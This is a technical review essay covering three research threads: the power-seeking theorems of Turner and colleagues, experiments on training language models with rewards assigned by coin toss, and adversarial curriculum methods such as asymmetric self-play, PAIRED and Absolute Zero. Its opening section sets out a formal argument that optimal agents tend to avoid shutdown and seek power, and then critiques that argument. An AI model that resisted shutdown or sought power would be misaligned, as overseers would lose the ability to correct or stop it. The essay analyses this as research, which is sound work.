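In a thought experiment, an agent at a fork can go left to a single end state or right to a choice of three. It stays forever in the end state it reaches and cares only about the reward there. If a program draws the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal in 3/4 of draws.

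The exact distribution doesn't matter, because any four different numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest is on the right. But it does matter how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare just the two states after the fork, and each direction would be best half the time.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this argument in order to settle a dispute. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, while others thought this projected human instincts onto machines. The paper defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve randomly drawn goals from there:

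POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V*(s) − R(s)).

The formula averages over the drawn reward functions, and V* is the best achievable value. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a discount close to 1, power is 1/2 after going left and 3/4 after going right.

The theorems use a symmetry argument. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of all the options after another, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Most reward functions therefore favour the larger set. Shutdown typically leads to one state with no further options, while staying on leaves many, so the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown, even though the proof doesn't assume a survival instinct.

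Actions that lead to greater power are usually optimal more often, but not always, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only 1/3 of randomly drawn reward functions.

The main objection is that trained agents' goals aren't drawn at random. Counting reward functions predicts behaviour only if agents end up with goals in roughly the proportions counted. Designers choose rewards for particular tasks, and they could choose one that makes accepting shutdown optimal. Training may also produce an agent that pursues something other than its reward, as happened with the CoinRun agents. Turner himself later made this point in his essay on reward. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal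 policies and leave learned policies to future work.

A defender could answer that the symmetry matters even if nobody draws the reward at random, because a designer who never thinks about shutdown has no particular reason to end up with one of the few rewards that favour it. This argument has some force when design is careless. But "most" here means most ways of rearranging rewards among states, and in a large world nearly all of these vary arbitrarily from one state to the next, like the hash-based rewards on Atari screens. Networks learn little from such rewards, and designers don't write them. The goals that a trained agent might plausibly have are a small, highly structured subset of those the theorems count, and the share that favours keeping options open could be larger or smaller in this subset than in the full set.

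## Rewards assigned by chance in language-model training

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on rewards assigned by coin toss and raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points. The result is surprising because such rewards, unlike those from a random reward function, don't depend on what the model does, so training on them should teach it nothing.

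### Group-relative policy optimisation

These experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example four.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
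4. The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is 0.

Now let a fair coin decide each reward. Four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes, and each outcome has a mirror image:

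| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

For any given set of answers, swapping which ones are rewarded and which are penalised reverses the update without changing its size, so the expected update is zero. This holds even if the model is usually right, because most of the answers in both groups are then correct, as Shao and colleagues point out.

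The model can change even when the expected update is zero. Fourteen of the 16 outcomes change it, so it takes a random walk. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spread of this walk depends on the model and the questions. The walk can also change average performance. If a step in one direction lowers accuracy by 1 point and the opposite step raises it by 3, the average effect is a gain of 1 point. Other numbers could produce an average loss.

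Clipping stops the effects of random rewards from cancelling out on average. Some implementations make several updates from the same answers and use clipping to limit how far these go. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability once ρ is above 1.2, and a negative advantage no longer lowers it once ρ is below 0.8. Random rewards therefore raise the probability on average when ρ is below 0.8 and lower it when ρ is above 1.2. A token that began with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ρ of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08. For such a token, clipping can only block decreases, which favours what the model already tends to write.

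### Results on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. The model scored 49.4% before this training on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct final answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
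| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward still reinforced largely sound reasoning. Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, rather than 0.5, also brought gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of 0 changed nothing.

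The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions were written after the models' training cutoff. Correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Other model families mostly did not benefit. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards. Its scores stayed roughly flat when it was rewarded by coin toss, for wrong answers or for formatting. Meta's Llama models gained little from these rewards or got worse.

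### Clipping and the habit of reasoning in code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it also wrote a prediction of its output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with coin-toss rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which amplifies a model's existing tendencies. In Qwen2.5-Math, these include writing code, which happens to improve its accuracy.

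The evidence about code is fairly good. Making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the requested format only in answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers persisted on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the only habit involved.

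The evidence about clipping is contradictory. Shao and colleagues found no robust improvement when they switched clipping off, although single runs sometimes improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model several times and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping made the model's outputs more predictable, but that didn't reliably make them more accurate.

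Chen and colleagues add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. A small bias from clipping could still matter, because a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of updates, n, while the larger part of the update points in random directions and grows roughly as √n. A bias one-seventeenth the size would equal the random part after about 300 updates, which is how many steps Shao and colleagues trained for.

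The training runs are more convincing than the calculation. In an early set of runs reported by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect. Five of the 15 runs with coin-toss rewards and groups of four answers still gained more than ten points, but none of the 15 with groups of eight did. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, but it could make gains more common in some models.

### Leaked test questions

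Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

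Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, so no model can have memorised the answers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding incorrect answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by tracing the retrieval to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

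Leakage clearly inflates scores on MATH-500, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than leakage. It tests the evaluation of long expressions rather than the solving of competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Mao and colleagues also obtained large gains in some runs on newly generated word problems. Their model had been trained on similar problems and may have learned the method, but it couldn't have memorised the answers.

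### Strong models and wrong rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models suffer less from wrong rewards. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards for these answers would exceed the group's average by a total of n(G − n)/G. With rewards assigned by coin toss, the expected total is zero. The expected "damage" is the difference, n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, it is 4 if half the answers are correct and 0.94 if 15 are.

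But the formula also gives 0.94 if only one answer is correct. Chen and colleagues respond that when most answers are correct, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups in which the main error is rewarding wrong answers. Even so, damage measures how much worse random rewards are than correct ones, so it can explain why training on random rewards harms a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

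Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the idea that a model's strength matters. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. In one run without clipping, the Llama model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps and then collapsed. When the training questions were harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much. Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence against leakage, but they also say that both the original Llama model and the model it imitated show signs of having seen MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's failure is better evidence, because it suggests that leakage alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

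### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

A stronger model usually writes better answers, so ordinary training can't separate the quality of the answers from other properties of the model. Mao and colleagues separated them by training two checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMo-2-7B on the same material. The earlier checkpoint was saved at the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text. The later one was saved shortly afterwards, 5 billion tokens into mid-training, which used selected data including arithmetic word problems.

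Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 word problems. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using the same coin-toss rewards and no clipping. They repeated this 16 times with fresh answers and tosses.

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
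| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. The same wrong answers earned rewards in both cases, so the damage formula can't explain the difference.

The averages are uncertain, however. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it measured how much the scores changed in either direction. The starting scores are also misleading, because the earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then generated another, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the generated question. If the program ignores everything after the real answer, the later checkpoint starts lower, at 14.5% compared with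 41.5% for the earlier one. Training still raised the later checkpoint to about 39% on average, while the earlier one fell to 29% or 21%, depending on the answers.

### Removing the task instruction

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. The model, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training, scored 20.5% on real word problems before this training. Four of 32 runs gained more than ten percentage points, and the best reached 68.5%.

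With the instruction removed as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Both the large gains and the large losses disappeared. With the instruction, eight runs had ended at 5% or lower, and the average final score was 17.5%, below the starting score. So the instruction made the model change more without making it better on average. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, so the instruction may not account for the whole effect.

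For Qwen too, the effect of random rewards depends on the kind of question used in training. Mao and colleagues cite experiments by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics. When it trained on general chat requests, random rewards hardly helped on one mathematics test and lowered the score on another.

### Reachability and its three stages

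Mao and colleagues use these results to define a model's reachability, the highest expected score that training can achieve from that model with a given budget and set of permitted methods. Models with the same current score can differ in reachability. Two early OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the word problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

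The average gain from coin tosses gives a lower limit on how much a model can improve without being told which answers are correct. Across OLMo-2's development, Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Average gain from correct rewards | Average gain from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Early pre-training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | End of pre-training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
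| Autodidactic (self-taught) | Start of mid-training | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

The timing depends on the task and the model. One checkpoint reached 97.5% with correct rewards on questions about invented facts given in the prompt, but its best result on arithmetic was 8.5%. SmolLM2, a smaller model, reached only the receptive stage.

The term "autodidactic" fits some runs but not most. The average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5% and four between 2.5% and 17.5%. Over 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Many gains also didn't last. Of 96 coin-toss runs in mid-training, 35 reached 50% at some point, but only 15 ended at or above that level. One run climbed to 90.5% after receiving correct rewards for its first 50 steps, then fell to 3% when coin tosses replaced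 them.

Some of the improvement comes from how the answers are presented. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or higher fall below 50% if the program accepts only answers on the line specified in the instruction.

### Judging a reward by benchmark gains

Mao and colleagues prove that a model can't learn which answers are right from rewards assigned by coin toss. If the same training is run twice with identical random draws but different answer keys, one of them wrong throughout, the two runs produce identical models, because the model writes the same answers, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates in both. Any improvement must come from what the model had already learned, the prompts and its own answers. Coin-toss training can bring out an ability such as solving problems in code, or make an existing skill easier to use, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the model consistently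 treats as right.

Researchers who report only the best run can reintroduce information from the answer key. Choosing one of eight runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but at the start of mid-training that choice made the difference between a result of 2.5% and one of 77.5%.

A gain on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a new reward contains useful information, unless it is larger than the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with coin tosses, and 13.8 with the format reward. A researcher who tested only the format reward might have credited it with the 13.8-point gain.

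The size of the gains also depends on the starting score, which may have been too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, mentions criticism that the untrained model should have scored 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If so, and if the final scores are right, rewards assigned by coin toss added only 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its initial score. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

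The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new method on several model families and including chance rewards as a control. The control also needs to be run more than once, because at the start of mid-training, chance rewards looked very effective in half of the coin-toss runs and almost useless or harmful in the other half.

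## Objectives set by an adversary

An adversarial objective is a goal or environment chosen by a second learner, which earns reward when the first learner struggles or fails. Unlike a random objective, it therefore depends on what the first learner can already do.

The adversary chooses the agent's task, for example where the goal is, which walls stand in the way or what question the agent must answer, and usually takes no part after that. In chess, by contrast, the rules fix the task, and an opponent can only respond to the agent's moves. The designer only has to specify what the adversary may vary, which takes less work than planning a sequence of training tasks.

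### Asymmetric self-play

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) has two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts from that state and must restore the original one. Alice sets each task by carrying it out, which shows that it can be done, though the reverse version also needs an environment in which changes can be undone.

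If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −c × t_B,

where c scales these rewards to match the main reward. The two share a limit of T steps, and if Bob fails, the program sets t_B to T − t_A. Alice's reward for a task that Bob fails is then c(T − 2t_A), as long as t_A is less than half of T.

Suppose T is 80 and c is 1:

- Alice opens a door in 5 steps and Bob repeats this in 5, so Alice earns 0.
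- Alice does something in 10 steps that Bob can't yet do, and earns 60.
- Alice does something in 30 steps that Bob can't yet do, and earns 20.

Alice does best with the shortest task that Bob fails, which is likely to be only slightly beyond Bob's current ability. Once Bob can do the task as quickly as Alice, Alice gets no reward for setting it and has to look for another.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that if neither policy can improve while the other stays the same, Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. If Alice received any reward on a task, Bob would be slower than her on it and could improve, so her reward must be zero. If Bob were slower than necessary on a task that Alice never sets, she could set it by the fastest route and receive a reward, which contradicts that result. The argument assumes a finite, deterministic environment, starting states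 that cover all of it, and policies that store a separate entry for every pair of states.

In one experiment, a maze contained a light switch, a key switch and a door. Alice at first touched none of them, then set tasks involving one object, then two and finally three. Bob also practised the main task of reaching a flag behind the door, and learned it much faster than an agent without self-play. When Alice acted at random, it never used more than one object. In the strategy game StarCraft, an agent with self-play learned to build more soldiers than one with a count-based bonus.

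Sukhbaatar and colleagues count only the episodes spent on the main task, not those spent on self-play. This is reasonable when the main task's reward is the main expense, for example because a person has to judge each attempt. If simulation is the main expense, their graphs overstate the saving.

### AMIGo

Alice can set only tasks that it has learned to carry out. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using a teacher that never acts in the environment. The teacher looks at a grid world at the start of an episode and picks one tile. The student must change what is on that tile, for example by walking onto it, picking up a key or opening a door. The student earns a reward for succeeding, and a larger one for succeeding quickly.

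The teacher's reward depends on a threshold of t* steps:

- +α if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more;
- −β if the student gets there sooner or never does.

The best settings were α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. If q is the probability that the student reaches a goal but needs at least t* steps, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3, which is positive when q is greater than 0.3. The threshold t* rises by one step whenever the student has reached ten goals in a row that each took it longer than t*, so goals that were once hard enough stop earning the teacher a positive reward.

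Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds whose layout changes every episode. In the "key corridor" tasks, the agent has to find the key to a locked room. In the "obstructed maze" tasks, it may also have to open chests and move obstacles. The table gives the average main reward at the end of training, which is always below 1 because the reward shrinks the longer the agent takes.

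| Task | AMIGo | Random network distillation | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium to hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo was the only method to earn any reward on the last two tasks, but it was unreliable. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.44 on one task and 0.34 on the other, so some runs did well while others learned little or nothing. The teacher's objective was only partly adversarial, because the teacher also received the main reward when the student solved the task. It received a bonus, too, for picking tiles whose contents change between episodes, which steers it towards doors and keys.

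### Paying for failure and paying for regret

AMIGo's teacher needs a threshold because it can't otherwise distinguish a hard goal from an impossible one. An adversary that designs whole environments has the same problem. Suppose it can choose between three corridors and is given the returns that the learner and an expert would get in each, where the expert's return is the best achievable.

| Corridor | Expert's return | Learner's return | Regret |
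|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure picks the walled-off corridor, where the learner's return is lowest but practice can't improve it. An adversary rewarded for regret, the expert's return minus the learner's, picks the long corridor, the only one where the learner can improve. If the learner catches up with the expert there, regret drops to zero and the adversary has to look elsewhere for reward.

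Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built an algorithm called PAIRED on this idea. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and a learned adversary fills them in. Since nobody has a perfect expert for every possible maze, a second agent, the antagonist, stands in for one. A round of training has four steps:

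1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the agent receives its negative.

If finishing quickly earns more, the antagonist's return is higher in easier mazes. The adversary therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the agent doesn't. Alice's reward creates the same pressure towards tasks just out of reach.

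Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, in which the agent can't improve alone and the adversary and antagonist can't improve together. They also prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group.

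This second condition is easy to violate. In Campero and colleagues' tasks, the main reward falls from 1 for an immediate success to 0.1 for a success at the last moment, and failure earns 0. The gap between failure and the slowest success is therefore 0.1, while the spread among successes is 0.9. Failing a maze that even an expert barely finishes in time produces only about 0.1 of regret, whereas solving a short maze slowly can produce several times as much. A policy that minimises its worst regret might therefore give up on the longest mazes.

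In the experiments, agents trained on automatically generated mazes and then, with no further training, attempted mazes designed by a person, the hardest of which required much longer routes to the goal. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials. Agents whose adversary was rewarded when they failed solved it in 10%, and agents trained on randomly placed obstacles never did. On a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. These percentages come from only 50 trials each, but the mazes built during training help explain them. Random placement rarely produces long walls, and the adversary rewarded for failure had no incentive to keep the goal reachable, while the solutions to PAIRED's mazes grew steadily longer.

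A test with a simulated hopping robot showed the difference more directly. Each adversary could push on the robot's joints, at first only gently. When the limit on force was removed, the adversary rewarded for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task possible.

### Estimating regret

PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on how skilled its antagonist is. If both agents fail a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary gets no reward for building it. Comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the agent's average attempt also biases the estimate. Two equally skilled agents that each reach the goal half the time will usually appear to differ by about 0.5.

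Many later methods work without an antagonist or a learned adversary. Prioritised level replay generates random environments, called levels. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and trains the agent on those with high estimates. Regret is commonly estimated in two ways. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent outperformed its own value estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts those value estimates from the agent's best return so far on the level.

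In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked what these estimates measure. They collected 2,500 levels for an agent trained to steer a simulated robot, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels that the agent solved only sometimes. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highly. The agent therefore did much of its training on levels from which it had nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the agent's value estimates, because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

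They replaced regret with a score they call learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The factor p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. If the returns in the corridor example are success rates, the long corridor scores 0.21 and the other two score 0.

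Agents trained in different ways steered a single robot about equally well on average across all solvable levels, but training on learnable levels gave clearly better results on each agent's own worst levels. A method that used something close to true regret did just as well. It scored levels by failure rate and, unlike the other methods, received only solvable levels. When Rutherford and colleagues removed that restriction, it chose impossible levels and did badly. Their results therefore count against the common estimates of regret, but not against regret itself.

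Learnability applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, and measuring p takes many attempts per level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, but *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose estimating regret from outcomes that are worse than the agent expected, instead of better. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a level, expects 0.8 halfway through and then fails. If both expectations were accurate and the level is deterministic, repeating the same first half would give an expected return of 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. But an agent can also overestimate its return on an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues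 give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for it.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

An accurate estimate of regret would make the adversary more likely to choose mazes where training can't reduce regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it earns 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while an expert on that maze would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. If the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes in which regret is at most 0.9, it keeps choosing the T-shaped ones, and the agent hardly ever practises on mazes where it could improve.

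Their lever game has the same structure. One of 64 levers is correct, and the adversary decides whether the agent is shown which one. All rewards are ten times as large when the answer is hidden, so guessing then has a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. An agent trained on high-regret levels practised guessing almost exclusively. It picked the right lever about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

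One remedy, ReMiDi, solves the game in stages. Once the worst regret has stopped falling, the algorithm freezes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the levels with that regret, removes those levels and repeats the process on the rest. Its agent guessed equally well and always chose the right lever when the answer was visible. However, the algorithm needs information about which levels look alike to the agent, which is rarely available outside small test problems.

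Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these environments to show the problem, which had seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that inaccurate estimates of regret don't keep pointing to the same hopeless levels. Scoring levels by learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score. An adversary keeps choosing the maze, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television, because outcomes that vary by chance look like outcomes that practice could improve.

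### Hard tasks and useful tasks

Even a task the agent can learn from may be irrelevant to what the designer wants. Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured this in the maze with the light switch. In the main task the light always starts off, and the agent has to turn it on before it can see anything else. When the light started on in 70% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well, because Alice often turned the light off and Bob had to turn it back on. The repeat version did poorly, because Bob was practising turning the light off. Both versions used the same reward formulas, so the benefit depended on whether the practice happened to resemble the main task.

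A related problem is that an adversary can change how often conditions occur. Suppose a shortcut is icy one day in ten and the agent can't see the ice. An adversary that makes it icy most of the time teaches the agent to avoid a route that would usually be best. Beukman and colleagues cite two remedies from earlier work. One corrects the training data to reflect how common each hidden condition really is, and the other uses a small sample of the levels that matter to guide the choice of levels. Both require the designer to know something about where the agent will be used, knowledge that an adversary was supposed to make unnecessary.

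Regret can still be defended on grounds of robustness. If nobody knows which levels the agent will meet, limiting its worst regret is worthwhile even if the agent does somewhat worse on common ones. Robustness is also why Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such an adversary against goal misgeneralisation, since a designer is likely to leave out the rare levels that reveal a wrong goal. This defence is weaker when the designer knows which levels are common.

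### Narrow loops

The two learners can also settle into a small set of tasks. In the experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that Alice's reward is an average over the tasks it sets, so Alice can maximize it by repeating the single task that is hardest for Bob. Their proof that Bob masters every task doesn't apply here, because training changes a neural network in small steps. If Alice never sets a particular task, these small changes may never lead it to discover that Bob is bad at that task. They suggest using several Alices and training them to behave differently.

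PAIRED's adversary also tends to build levels that are too much alike. Mead and colleagues report that learned adversaries usually do worse than replaying random levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that much of this gap is due to tuning. With the right weight on a term that rewards the adversary for varied choices, PAIRED was competitive with the other methods of the time.

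Replay methods can train only on levels that the random generator produces. Mead and colleagues use mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only path, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Random generation rarely produces mazes that require the key. Their learned adversary builds each maze piece by piece as the agent explores it, so the program can reward each of the adversary's choices soon after it is made instead of scoring only the whole maze. This method matched or beat the replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

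### Language models that write their own problems

Since 2025 researchers have applied the same idea to language models, with one model or copy writing problems and another solving them. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model does both. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of the three from the others. For example, it may have to find an input that makes the program print 1. Python runs the program to obtain the true output and later checks the answer. For the role of proposer, the model earns

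- 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds;
- 1 − p otherwise, where p is the solver's success rate.

In Huang, Yu and colleagues' *R-Zero* (2025), two copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver, take turns training on mathematics questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key, without being checked by a program. If p is the share of answers that match the key, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

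| p | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's Challenger, before the penalty | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty. R-Zero gives the highest reward for questions on which the Solver is evenly split. In R-Zero, however, p measures agreement among the Solver's answers, not correctness. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer six times in ten, that answer is treated as correct, and the Challenger receives a reward of 0.8 for the question.

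Absolute Zero started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The table gives the average of the models' coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model was trained only on code. But Qwen models are a doubtful test case, because one gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from rewards assigned by coin toss. The Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from reinforcement learning on an existing set of problems.

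It is also unclear how much the proposer's reward contributes. Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which started with an average score of 39.8. Training both roles raised the average to 46.8, while training only the solver and prompting the model to write problems raised it to 45.4. About four fifths of the gain therefore came without an adversarial objective. Showing the proposer examples of its earlier problems and asking for something different mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8 without them.

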